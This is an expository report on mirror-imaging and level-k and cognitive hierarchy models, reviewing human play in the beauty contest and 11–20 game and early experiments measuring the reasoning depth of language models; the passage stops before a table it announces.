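# Do language models project their own reasoning onto adversaries?

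## Mirror-imaging, level-k reasoning and how people play

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary reasons, values and perceives in the same way as the person assessing it. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where it describes an analyst who doesn't know what a foreign government is thinking, guesses that it will do what the analyst's own government would do, and comes to treat that guess as a forecast. The more general error is projection, which is using one's own reasoning or preferences as the estimate of someone else's.

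People now ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, about opponents. A negotiator asks what the other side will settle for; a military planner might ask how a rival would respond to a blockade. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, note that people increasingly take strategic advice from such systems, and that users of a less sophisticated model may be open to exploitation by users of a better one. But a sophisticated model can still give bad advice if it misjudges how the opponent reasons. If a model can think ten steps ahead and its advice is based on the opponent doing the same, when the opponent thinks only two steps ahead, the advice will be wrong and the extra reasoning will have made it worse.

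We should therefore distinguish two quantities. Own depth is the number of steps of "they think that I think" that a player can carry out, and attributed depth is the number the player believes the opponent carries out. Much of the evidence on language models comes from a few simple games, because economists have spent three decades measuring how people play them and because, in a well-designed game, a single number seems to reveal how many steps a player took. The human data are harder to interpret than this suggests.

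### Projected reasoning and projected values

The standard text on mirror-imaging is Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer wrote most of it between 1978 and 1986 as articles for analysts inside the CIA, which later published the collection. Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would under similar circumstances. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a sign of mirror-imaging.

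Heuer has two separate objections to such sentences: people in other cultures do not think the way the analyst does, and they see their interests differently. Some American analysts missed the second point in 1977, when they dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site on the grounds that Pretoria had no enemy to use a bomb on. Heuer makes both points in the book's chapter 14, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, where he writes that Americans often misperceive both another country's national interest and how that country actually makes its decisions.

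The first error is projected reasoning, and the second is preference projection, in which the assessor assumes the opponent has the assessor's own goals and values. Both can produce the same wrong forecast. For example, a general expects a besieged garrison to surrender because it cannot win, but the garrison fights on. Its commander may not have worked out that the position was hopeless, or may have known this and cared more about holding the town for another week. A better estimate of how far ahead the commander thinks would correct the general's mistake in the first case but not in the second.

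The definition also includes perception. Heuer gives the example of chess, where players see their own options fairly well but have much more trouble seeing the board as their opponent sees it. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging is sometimes unavoidable, because an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing else to go on. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* advises placing little confidence in a judgment reached that way.

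Laboratory games are useful here because the rules fix what each player stands to gain. Players may still care about fairness or about looking clever, but little room is left for disagreement over values, so they differ mainly in how they reason.

### The beauty contest and its equilibrium

The best-known of these games goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A competitor who wants to win ignores personal taste and guesses what the average reader will choose, or what the average reader expects the average reader to choose. Keynes thought some people carried this reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree and beyond.

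Economists turned this into a game called the beauty contest, or guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to a fraction *p* of the average, usually two thirds, wins a fixed prize, and tied players split it.

A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 33.3, or slightly lower in a small group, because the player's own guess pulls the average down. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. With *p* below 1, the beauty contest has exactly one, in which everybody picks 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. If some players pick positive numbers, the target is below the highest number picked, because it is a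 fraction of the average. Whoever picked the highest number would therefore do better by going lower. The same argument applies to any new highest number above 0, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0.

A second argument leads to the same answer. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everybody sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If everybody sees that everybody sees it, the limit drops to 29.6, and so on. Each further step requires one more assumption about what other people have understood.

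*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) explains that equilibrium requires players to respond sensibly to their beliefs and to have correct beliefs about one another. A player can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, someone who guesses 0 when the average guess turns out to be 36 has made no mathematical mistake, but will almost certainly lose because they misjudged the other players.

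Full projection also leads to a guess of 0. A player who believes that everyone else will reason exactly as they do, and so choose the same number, needs a number that equals two thirds of itself, and only 0 does. An observer therefore can't tell from a guess of 0 alone whether it came from equilibrium reasoning or perfect mirror-imaging.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Real players stop somewhere on the way down. The level-k model describes where. A level-0 player does not reason about others at all, and a level-k player best-responds to level k−1. In the beauty contest, level 0 stands for a random pick from 0 to 100, which averages 50, and the rest follows by multiplication:

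guess at level k = 50 × p^k

With *p* = 2/3 this gives 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9, 6.6 and so on towards 0. With *p* = 1/2 the values fall faster: 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the same idea in parallel, in papers published in 1994 and 1995, using games in which each player picks a row or column from a small table of payoffs. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, report that the first paper put roughly 25% of players at level 1, 50% at level 2 and 25% at the Nash equilibrium, with almost none at level 0. The second paper added a "worldly" type, who knows that the other types exist but believes that nobody else knows this.

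There is something odd about a level-5 player in this scheme. Such a player has worked through five rounds of reasoning and come away convinced that every other person in the room worked through exactly four. Camerer and colleagues replaced that belief with a mixture. In their cognitive hierarchy model, the share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that has a single parameter, here the average number of steps, τ (tau):

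f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

They chose this form on the reasoning that each further step strains working memory, so the proportion of people who go on to the next one should keep shrinking. A step-k player knows the relative shares of everyone below and ignores the possibility that anyone else thinks as far or farther. The player's belief about the share of step-h players, for any h below k, is therefore

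g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

and the player's guess s(k) in the beauty contest is *p* times the average guess that this belief implies:

s(k) = p × [g(0) × s(0) + … + g(k−1) × s(k−1)], with s(0) = 50

Take τ = 1.5 and *p* = 2/3. The Poisson formula gives 22.3% step-0 players and 33.5% step-1 players. A step-2 player considers only those two groups and rescales them to add up to one, which makes 40% and 60%. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two thirds of 40 is about 26.7. (Kader and Lee use the same 40–60 example. Their printed formula for the step leaves out the factor *p*, although their text includes it.)

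| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 1% |

The columns differ after the first step. Level-k guesses approach 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses level off, and at τ = 1.5 they never fall below about 22.3, however many steps a player reasons. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason many steps have nearly accurate beliefs about a population that mostly reasons only a few. By contrast, Camerer and colleagues point out that a level-k player's beliefs become less accurate as k rises.

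Both models assume a kind of overconfidence, since every player thinks that all the others reason less deeply. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people overrate their relative skill. They also tested a version in which step-k players recognise other step-k players, and it fitted worse across five data sets. The standard models of human play therefore assume that players see opponents as less sophisticated versions of themselves, which is quite different from mirror-imaging of reasoning.

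In these models, a single choice also reveals little about a player's own depth. Georganas and colleagues give each player a capacity (the most steps the player could carry out in a given game) and a level (the steps the player uses, given a belief about the opponent). The level cannot exceed the capacity. A player who expects a level-1 opponent plays level 2 whether their capacity is 2 or 4. In this report's terms, a level-2 choice implies an attributed depth of one and an own depth of at least two.

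### How people play the beauty contest

Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks each time. In the first round, the mean guess was 36.73 when *p* was two thirds and 27.05 when *p* was one half. Nobody in either condition chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Guesses clustered around the values that level-k reasoning predicts, with almost half near step 1 or step 2 and between 6% and 10% at step 3 or beyond. If players started from the maximum of 100 when *p* was two thirds, successive steps would give 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. Nagel concluded that this pattern fits the data poorly and that most players start from 50.

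Reasoning to step 2 worked well against the other players. The best guess, given their choices, was about 25 with *p* = 2/3 and about 13.5 with *p* = 1/2, both within Nagel's band for step 2. With *p* = 2/3, a level-5 player guessing 6.6 would have missed the best guess by more than 18 points.

Guesses fell in later rounds, and by the fourth round of the *p* = 1/2 sessions more than half were below 1. To test whether players were learning to think more deeply, Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50. The most common depth stayed at step 2, so players were taking about the same number of steps from a starting point that kept dropping. A simple rule, in which players cut further after aiming too high and less after aiming too low, described 73% of the adjustments. A run of guesses falling towards 0 is therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning, at least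 once players have seen earlier results.

Other groups guess lower from the start. Camerer and colleagues collected 24 beauty contest data sets and estimated τ for each. The table lists some of those in which *p* was two thirds.

| Group | Mean guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
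| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| German students (Nagel's) | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |

The newspaper readers chose to enter a published contest, so they don't represent the public well. Across all 24 data sets, the estimates average 1.61, with a median of 1.30. Camerer and colleagues also fitted the model to 60 games other than the beauty contest and found a median of 1.55. They suggest 1.5 as a reasonable default for predicting a new game. The model failed in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where players often chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of thinking steps reaches. Its best fit for those games treated everyone as choosing at random.

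Estimates of how many steps people reason depend on the model used to calculate them. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts readers of financial newspapers at 1.91 steps, while the table puts them at 3.0. Both figures describe the same behaviour, a mean guess of 23, but the first uses a level-k model, in which 50 × (2/3)^1.91 is about 23, and the second uses a different model. Comparisons between people and language models need to use a single scale.

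A low average among game theorists is also ambiguous. They can carry the reasoning further than most people, and they had every reason to expect the same of their opponents, who were also game theorists. Both their own reasoning and the reasoning they expect from others lower their guesses. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for players in general, noting that those who guess above 0 may be unable to reason their way to 0 or may doubt that others will.

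A two-player version of the game removes some of that doubt. With two players, the target is always nearer to the lower number, so 0 never loses, whatever the opponent does. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) reports in its review of the human literature that only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of audience members at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0 in this version. The students averaged 36 and the conference audiences 22. A low opinion of the opponent doesn't justify choosing a higher number, so the people who did so had failed to see the structure of the game, which is a limit on their own reasoning.

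How many steps of reasoning players take depends on effort as well as ability. When experimenters raised the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round, in a version of the game whose equilibrium is 72, the estimated τ roughly doubled. Camerer and colleagues also observe that players sometimes take more steps when asked to state what they expect others to choose. Measuring attributed depth by asking about it may therefore change the behaviour under study.

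### The 11–20 game

Another drawback of the beauty contest as a measuring instrument is that its best response is sensitive to small changes in belief. A player who is only fairly sure that the others are at level 1 should guess something quite different from 22.2. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game without this problem. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

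A level-0 player makes the obvious request, 20, which is the most money available for certain. The best response to 20 is 19 (level 1), which pays 39 in total. The best response to 19 is 18 (level 2), and the best response to 18 is 17 (level 3). These choices remain best across a wide range of beliefs. For example, 18 is the best request for anyone who thinks that more than 52.5% of players will ask for 19. The bonus doesn't reduce the other player's payoff, so a considerate player has no reason to avoid undercutting them.

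No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by changing. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, requesting 15 or 16 with a probability of 25% each, 17 with 20%, 18 with 15%, 19 with 10% and 20 with 5%. Given these probabilities, every request from 15 to 20 is worth 20 shekels on average (17, for example, brings 17 plus a 15% chance of 20 more), so neither player gains by switching.

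Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Other students from the same pool played two variants. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the "costless" variant, a player who asks for any number below 20 gets a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so choosing a still lower number costs nothing.

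| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Basic game (108 people) | Cycle (72) | Costless (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 11–15 | 5 to 9 | 25% | 14% | 3% | 12% |

*The equilibrium column applies to the basic and cycle versions.*

In the basic game, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and nearly all of them explained the choice in level-k terms when later asked to write down their reasons. Requests below 17 mostly didn't come from deeper reasoning, although a level-k model would read them that way. Only one student described 16 as the fourth step of an argument, nobody explained a lower number that way, and many called their choice a guess. Fitting a cognitive hierarchy model to the same data gives a τ of 2.36, rather higher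 than the usual figure for beauty contests. The best request against these students was 17, which would have earned about 23 shekels on average. A request of 16 would have earned about 22.4, and a request of 15 would have earned about 16.

People stop at three steps even though subtracting one from 17 is no harder than subtracting one from 18. The cost of choosing a lower number does not explain this, since people went no deeper in the costless variant. Arad and Rubinstein infer that players stop because they do not believe that others will take more than two steps. If so, the limit is on how deeply players expect others to reason, and they may well be able to reason further themselves. Six of the students wrote that the chain of reasoning eventually returns to 20, so they had seen well past the third step before deciding to stop there.

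The cycle variant fits this account. A small boost to the appeal of 20 moved the most common request from 17 to 19, apparently because players expected more people to choose 20. The change can hardly have reduced their ability to reason. But Arad and Rubinstein inferred beliefs from choices and written comments rather than measuring them directly, and they allow that a cognitive limit may explain those beliefs. Most people lose track of a sentence once it nests four thoughts inside one another, with A thinking about what B thinks about A's view of B's view of A. If hardly anyone talks or reasons that way in daily life, it is sensible to expect that others won't do so in a game.

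### One person, several depths

All of this would be more useful if each person reasoned to the same depth from one game to the next. Georganas and colleagues tested that with 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University, who played ten games from two families. Four were "undercutting games", close relatives of the 11–20 game, in which a player gains by choosing a number one below the opponent's. The other six were two-person guessing games, in which each player has a separate range of permitted numbers and earns more the closer their guess is to a set multiple of the other player's.

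A person's level was moderately stable within the undercutting games but not at all stable within the guessing games. Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families of games. Knowing which of two people played at a higher level in one family also did not help predict which would do so in the other. The evidence on cognitive ability is mixed. The students took five short tests, including IQ questions and a memory test, and their scores generally failed to predict their levels, but other researchers have found that people with higher scores on cognitive tests guess lower in the beauty contest.

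In some of these games, the level assigned to a player may not describe how they reasoned. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed and very few players picked that choice. The players who didn't pick it were probably not best-responding to any belief about their opponent, yet the statistical procedure would still have assigned each of them a level. Far more players had matched the level-k predictions exactly in an earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, which used the same guessing games. Those players had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on calculating best responses before they began. Georganas and colleagues think that this preparation may have prompted the level-k reasoning that the experiment recorded.

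The students in Ohio played each game against three opponents: one drawn at random, the one with the best test scores in the session and the one with the worst. Some changed their choices against the stronger opponent, as expected if the level they play reflects a belief about the other person. Neither their own test scores nor their usual levels predicted which students would adjust.

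## How projection could be told apart from other explanations

A guess of 22 in the two-thirds beauty contest is evidence of what the player expected the others to guess, whether the player can take two steps of reasoning or a hundred.

### What a guess implies about the other players

In a large group, a player who best-responds guesses *p* times the average they expect, so a guess of x implies an expected average of about x/*p*. With *p* = 2/3, a guess of 22 implies an expected average of 33, and a guess of 2 implies one of 3.

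In a small group the calculation needs a correction for the player's own effect on the average. If there are n players and the others average m, the best guess is

x = p × (n − 1) × m / (n − p)

*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) gives this formula for *p* = 2/3. In its groups of eight, the best reply to an average of 50 is 31.8 instead of 33.3, and a guess of 22 implies that the player expects an average of 34.6. The method fails with two players, because 0 is a good guess under any belief.

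Dividing a player's guess by *p* to infer their belief assumes that the player best-responded to that belief. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a control task that checks whether people can best-respond by showing them the other players' numbers before they choose. In the nine-player version, 59 of 72 people gave the best response. For the other 13, dividing a guess by *p* could easily yield a belief they never held. Researchers can run the same check on a language model before they infer beliefs from its guesses.

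A player who best-responds with a positive guess x expects the others to guess x/p on average, which is higher than x. The level-k model assumes that players reason exactly one step further than they expect their opponents to, so a researcher who classifies a language model as level 2 or level 5 has already assumed that it doesn't project its own depth of reasoning. The scale of levels in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) relies on this assumption. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, loosen it by letting a player believe that the opponent is either less sophisticated or equally sophisticated. A simple version of their model often explained the data from five published papers better than level-k or equilibrium did. By contrast, Camerer and colleagues found that their own model fitted worse when players could recognise their equals.

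A player who fully projects can't stop at 22, because the same reasoning would lead everyone else to 22 and make a lower guess better, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. A player who projects but can't complete all the steps stops at a number above 0, and a level-k analysis would attribute that guess to a belief that the others reason less deeply.

When an experimenter tells a model that it is playing against itself, a high guess is not clearly a mistake. If eight exact copies of one program all guess 40, the target is 26.7, and they all miss it by the same distance and split the prize. They would also split it at 0 or at 90. The argument for guessing lower assumes that a player can change its guess while the others' guesses stay the same, which is false of copies that are certain to choose alike. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so copies may give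 different numbers, and then a lower guess can win.

### Separating ability from belief

Economists have separated a player's own depth of reasoning from the depth the player attributes to opponents by holding one of them fixed. Agranov and colleagues varied the opponents by having undergraduates at New York University play the two-thirds game against seven other undergraduates, seven economics graduate students with training in such games, or seven computers that picked numbers at random.

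The undergraduates guessed 28.6 on average against the graduate students and 35.1 against one another. One in ten guessed below 1 against the graduate students, and nobody did so against fellow undergraduates. The mean against the computers was 34.3, close to the mean against fellow undergraduates, but 49% of the guesses fell in the level-1 band, compared with 25% against fellow undergraduates. The computers are level 0 by design, so even a student who can take ten steps of reasoning should take only one. An observer who saw only those guesses would therefore have classified even the most able students as level 1.

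The graduate students also gave players an opponent above their own level, which the standard models rule out. Agranov and colleagues adjusted the model by assuming that an undergraduate places the graduates exactly one level higher. A level-2 undergraduate, who would normally guess 22, then expects the graduates to guess about 14 and so guesses just below 10, which is a level-4 guess on the usual scale.

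In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) told 293 people in Taiwan that their opponents were fully rational computers, which gave them no reason to use fewer steps of reasoning than they could. The same people also played against choices that other participants had made. In the guessing games, 30% showed the highest level of rationality against the computers and 16% against the human choices, so low expectations of others had hidden some of their ability. But about 70% still reasoned fewer than three steps across both types of game they played. People's own depth of reasoning is therefore limited too, and a fully rational opponent is probably the best available way to measure that limit.

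The opposite approach is to raise a player's ability and keep the opponent's the same. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, call this the tutorial method. Students in Barcelona played a version of the 11–20 game in which a tie pays both players a little extra, so that the chain of reasoning ends at 11 instead of looping back to 20. The experimenters then taught them the whole chain and had them play again against people who had not been taught it. A student who had asked for 17 only because they expected the opponent to ask for 18 has no reason to change that request after the lesson.

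In the main experiment students knew whether their opponent belonged to a stronger or a weaker group, defined by subject of study or by a test score. The lesson changed their requests as follows:

| Student's group | Opponent's group | Average change in request |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | −0.71 |
| Stronger | Weaker | No significant change |
| Weaker | Weaker | −0.85 |
| Weaker | Stronger | −1.92 |

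Students' own ability limited their reasoning mainly when they faced somebody at least as good as themselves, and most of all when they expected the opponent to out-reason them. Alaoui and Penta's explanation is that such players cannot work out what a deeper thinker would do, so they reason as deeply as they can and stop. Their choices then understate how sophisticated they think the opponent is. In a second experiment, 60 students played without any labels, and the lesson made no significant difference. Alaoui and Penta infer that people who know nothing about an opponent assume they themselves are the more sophisticated player.

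The method assumes that learning the solution doesn't change a student's opinion of people who haven't learned it. A student who projects would violate this assumption. People do project knowledge. According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, game-show contestants who knew the answer to a question overestimated how many others knew it, even though accurate estimates earned them money. Some of the drop in the table may therefore be projection. The second experiment suggests that the effect is not large, since students who had just learned the full argument did not begin to treat untaught strangers as if they knew it too. With 60 students, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

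### People who expect others to choose as they do

In most games, projection and good strategy are hard to tell apart. A person who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and expects the other player to cooperate may be projecting, or may be cooperating because of that expectation. In *Isn't everyone like me?*, Rubinstein and Salant (2016) use a game in which projection and good strategy predict opposite links between a player's own choice and the choice they expect from the other player. Each player chooses A or B. A pays $30 whatever the other player does. B pays $70 if the other player chooses A, and nothing if both choose B. For someone maximising expected money, B is the better choice once the probability that the other player chooses A passes 43%.

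The participants were current and former students from many countries, nearly all of whom had taken a course in game theory. They ranked the four possible outcomes, chose an action and estimated what share of several hundred other players would choose A. After discarding inconsistent answers, Rubinstein and Salant had 547 people left and focused on the 74% whose rankings showed that they cared mainly about their own payoff. Some of this group chose an action before estimating, and the rest estimated first.

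| Expected share of others choosing A | Chose A (choice first) | Chose A (estimate first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 11% | 50% |
| 20–39% | 44% | 36% |
| 40–59% | 62% | 58% |
| 60–79% | 70% | 62% |
| 80–99% | 85% | 63% |

If people were reasoning strategically, the figures would fall from top to bottom, but they rise. Among people who chose first, those who picked A expected 60% of the others to pick A, while those who picked B expected 46% to pick A. By the A players' own estimate, B would have earned them about $42 on average instead of $30. Dislike of risk could explain why any one of them played safe, but not why playing safe became more common as B became less risky.

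The pattern was weaker when people gave the estimate before choosing, and fewer of them chose A (56%, compared with 63% when they chose first). Rubinstein and Salant speculate that the question prompts a thought such as "my instinct is A, but the other player will have the same instinct, so B is better". If so, some projection happens when people explain a choice they have already made. An experimenter who asks a language model for its beliefs should try both orders, since the order might affect its answer for a similar reason.

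### When one's own choice is good evidence

Psychologists have studied this tendency outside games since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam also expected more cheating from others. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent". Students who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that 23.3% would agree.

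The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to the word "false" in "false consensus effect". A person's own choice is one observation from the population, so it is some evidence of what others would choose. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors treat this valid inference as an error when the one observation is of oneself.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far one observation should move an estimate. Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the board and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the student's own choice is the only evidence, the student should expect a share of two thirds after saying yes and one third after saying no. Two rational students who choose differently should therefore disagree by 33 percentage points. The gap in the sandwich-board study was 40 points, so much of it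 could have been sound inference. More generally, if a person has N observations, including their own choice, the estimate should be 1/(N + 2) higher if they chose yes than if they chose no. For someone who has also seen what 20 other people chose, that difference is about 4 points.

Projection becomes an error when people give themselves more weight than this. Krueger and Clement (1994) found this error in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. They asked 122 undergraduates whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and then what percentage of adults would agree. On every statement, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. To isolate the excess, Krueger and Clement correlated each person's answers with the errors in that person's estimates. The average correlation was small but significant, at 0.16, and it did not shrink when they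 warned people about the bias or showed them the true percentage after each estimate. In a later experiment, the bias persisted even when people saw 20 randomly chosen others give a unanimous answer.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, paid participants for accurate estimates and reached a different conclusion from Krueger and Clement. Their 128 participants, in groups of four, each decided whether to trigger a lottery that cost every group member €2 and paid one of them €10. They then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had chosen the lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer. Participants gave their own choice *less* weight than other people's when the experimenters told them how many people in their own group had chosen the lottery. When they saw only their payoff, from which they could have worked out the same number, their estimates leaned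 towards their own choice. Engelmann and Strobel attribute this to poor use of information rather than egocentricity. The payments may account for part of the disagreement with Krueger and Clement, whose students received course credit. Both experiments suggest that people can have good evidence about others and still rely on their own responses.

Dawes's defence also requires that the self belong to the population being predicted, and mirror-imaging usually fails to meet this condition. A CIA analyst predicting what the Indian cabinet will do is not a member of that cabinet, and a language model is not a member of any general staff. But when a model faces another copy of itself, its own reasoning is excellent evidence about its opponent. People seem somewhat sensitive to whether they belong to the group they are judging. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier study in which students projected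 too much onto the general population and their own gender but not onto groups they did not belong to. It is unclear whether people show the same restraint when judging an enemy government.

### Four reasons a model might expect rational opponents

Suppose a language model guesses 2 in a two-thirds game against ordinary people. It has behaved as though they would average 3, but groups of people usually average between 20 and 40. At least four explanations are possible.

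The model may be projecting, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, defines as "attributing one's own reasoning patterns to opponents". It may have learned a belief about this kind of opponent from its training text, and that belief could be wrong for reasons unrelated to how the model itself reasons. It may recognise the game and recall the textbook solution, 0, without forming any view of the other players. Or it may be playing a role. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), for example, gave every model in every game the instruction "You are a rational game-theory player", and a model that then plays close to equilibrium may only be following that instruction.

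The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | New description of the opponent | Larger model or more thinking, same opponent | Evidence of the opponent's actual play | Unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Little change, or less projection onto opponents described as unlike the model | Expects deeper reasoning from the opponent | Adjusts too little | Expectation follows the model's own depth in the new game |
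| Learned belief | Large change | Expects no deeper reasoning, though the estimate may become more accurate | Moves towards the evidence | Carries over, less precisely |
| Textbook recall | No change | Little change once the model knows the game | No change | Effect disappears |
| Role set by the prompt | Little change if the role calls for equilibrium play | Little change | Depends on the role | Persists as long as the wording does |

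The third column offers the most direct test of projection, because the opponent has not changed and a well-founded belief about it should not become deeper. But a larger model has probably also memorised more game theory, so the comparison is more convincing in a game the model is unlikely to have seen. A lower guess after more thinking is also ambiguous because, as in the tutorial experiments, it may mean only that the model could not previously complete as many steps of reasoning as its belief about the opponent called for.

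Testing the model against opponents who choose at random avoids that second problem. The best guess against a large group of them is 33.3, and finding it takes one step of reasoning. More time to think shouldn't lower the guess of a model that can take that step. If the guess falls anyway, a limit on the model's ability can't be the cause, and projection becomes a serious possible explanation, alongside recall and role-playing. Asking the model what average it expects would help to distinguish these three. A model that projects should give a low number, whereas one that recalls the textbook answer may say 50 and still guess 0.

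Engelmann and Strobel's participants used information about others when they received it directly but neglected it when they had to deduce it. Similarly, a model that sticks to its first opinion after reading a long list of an opponent's moves might be projecting, or it might have failed to extract the pattern. Giving it the same evidence as a one-line summary would show which. To test for role-playing, researchers can delete the instruction and change nothing else. If the model then expects much less of its opponents, the instruction caused the difference.

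## Experiments that measure how deeply models reason

Few experiments on language models have included controls like these. More often, researchers take a game that economists have given to people, have a language model play it many times, fit a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model to its choices, and compare the estimate with the one for people. They usually call this estimate the language model's depth of reasoning, although it also depends on what the language model expects the other players to do.

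### GPT-4 and the early comparisons

An early result made language models look shallow. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, play a beauty contest with *p* set to 0.8 against four other copies of GPT-4. They turned its average first-round guess into a depth by running the level-k formula backwards:

depth = log(average guess / 50) / log(p)

GPT-4's depth was 0.25 when it had to answer at once, which corresponds to an average guess of about 47. Undergraduates in laboratory experiments had averaged about 35, a depth of 0.87, but they played the two-thirds game, while GPT-4 played with *p* at 0.8. At 0.8, a full step of reasoning lowers the guess only from 50 to 40, so a shift of a few points changes the depth a good deal. GPT-4's lower depth therefore may not mean that it reasoned less deeply than the undergraduates.

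The prompt made a large difference too.

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 to do | Depth |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.25 |
| Predict the other players' choices, then answer | 0.57 |
| Answer as a "game expert" | 0.89 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 1.25 |
| Simulate the opponents (one layer) | 1.18 |
| Simulate the opponents (two layers) | 1.89 |

Instructing GPT-4 to think step by step was enough on its own to make it reason more deeply than the laboratory subjects. Giving it the role of an expert also more than tripled its depth of reasoning, so assigning a model a role in an experiment can affect the depth measured.

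The last two rows come from a method that Zhang and colleagues designed. The model first works out each opponent's choice in a separate session and then responds to those simulated choices. With two layers, the simulated opponents also simulate everyone else. The experimenters, rather than the model, thus set how deeply the model assumes its opponents reason. Against opponents who answered immediately, GPT-4 won 82% of rounds with one layer of simulation and 77% with two. Against opponents who used one layer, adding the second layer raised its win rate from 52% to 60%. Each figure comes from only about 100 rounds, so the five-point drop could be chance, but both changes are in the direction that level-k theory predicts.

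### Six models in three games

Kader and Lee (October 2025 version) make the most detailed comparison with people. They tested three standard models (GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The models played the beauty contest, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 two-person guessing games, and the 11–20 game. Each model played each condition in 100 independent sessions, with each session standing in for one student in a laboratory. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had little effect.

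Before the games, Kader and Lee asked each model about the rules and which choice would pay most if it knew what the others had chosen. Every model passed this test for the beauty contest and the 11–20 game. In the two-person guessing games, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly all the best-response questions wrong, so Kader and Lee left them out.

To fit the level-k model to the beauty contest, they assumed that each answer came from one of six types of player: one that guesses at random, one for each of levels 1 to 4, and one that plays the equilibrium. A player of a given type makes the guess that the theory predicts, plus some random error. If f(k) is the share of type k, and h(k, y) is the probability that a type-k player gives the answer y, the log-likelihood of the 100 answers is

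log L = Σ ln [ Σ f(k) × h(k, y) ]

where the outer sum runs over the answers and the inner one over the types. Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the shares that make this number as large as possible. For the cognitive hierarchy model, the same method finds the best-fitting τ. Kader and Lee then drew new samples from the 100 answers and refitted the model to each, which gave the 95% confidence intervals in the table.

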